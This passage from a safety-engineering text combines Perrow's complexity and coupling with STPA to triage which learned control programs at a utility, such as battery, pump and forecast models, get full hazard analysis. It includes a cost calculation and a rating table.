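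This calculation defines coupling more precisely than Perrow did, and it uses the results of an STPA, since it requires a hazard, a command and the feedback that would reveal it. Both approaches are more necessary when the controller is learned. Answering Perrow's question about slack shows whether anybody could contain the program, and the control diagram shows who would have to and what they would need to see.

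### Using the chart to choose where to analyse

A full STPA costs more than most utilities can afford for every piece of software. Suppose a utility has 60 learned models and a full analysis takes 100 hours. Analysing them all would take 6,000 hours. If engineers spend two hours rating each model and then analyse only the 12 that look worst, the total is:

60 × 2 + 12 × 100 = 1,320 hours

The ratings would need three entries, because Perrow's two properties leave out the harm:

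| System | Complexity | Time to correct a mistake | Worst loss | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast that staff read a day ahead | Low | Hours | Extra cost | Compare forecasts with results |
| Program that fills a water tower holding two days' supply | Low | A day or more | Low pressure | Short STPA of the pump commands |
| Battery program behind a 4 MW transformer | High | 78 minutes or less | Blackout on one network | Full STPA |
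| One supplier's program on 500 such networks | High | Minutes, if all follow one signal | Blackouts across a region | Full STPA, and ask whether to allow it |

Perrow's willingness to refuse a system is most useful in the last row. If each network serves 2,500 homes, one bad update on a cold evening could cut off 1.25 million homes. A regulator could reasonably decide that no single supplier should control that many networks, however good its analysis.

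Screening could also direct analysis to the wrong systems. The planners at Snorre A would probably have given their operation a modest rating, and operators at Moerdijk thought a restart was routine. To reduce this risk, two people could rate each system separately, and a serious disagreement would be a reason to analyse it. The utility could repeat the rating after a change of supplier, equipment or operating mode. It could also draw a coarse control diagram for every system, including those with low ratings, because an engineer cannot judge how much time there is to correct a mistake without knowing who would notice it.
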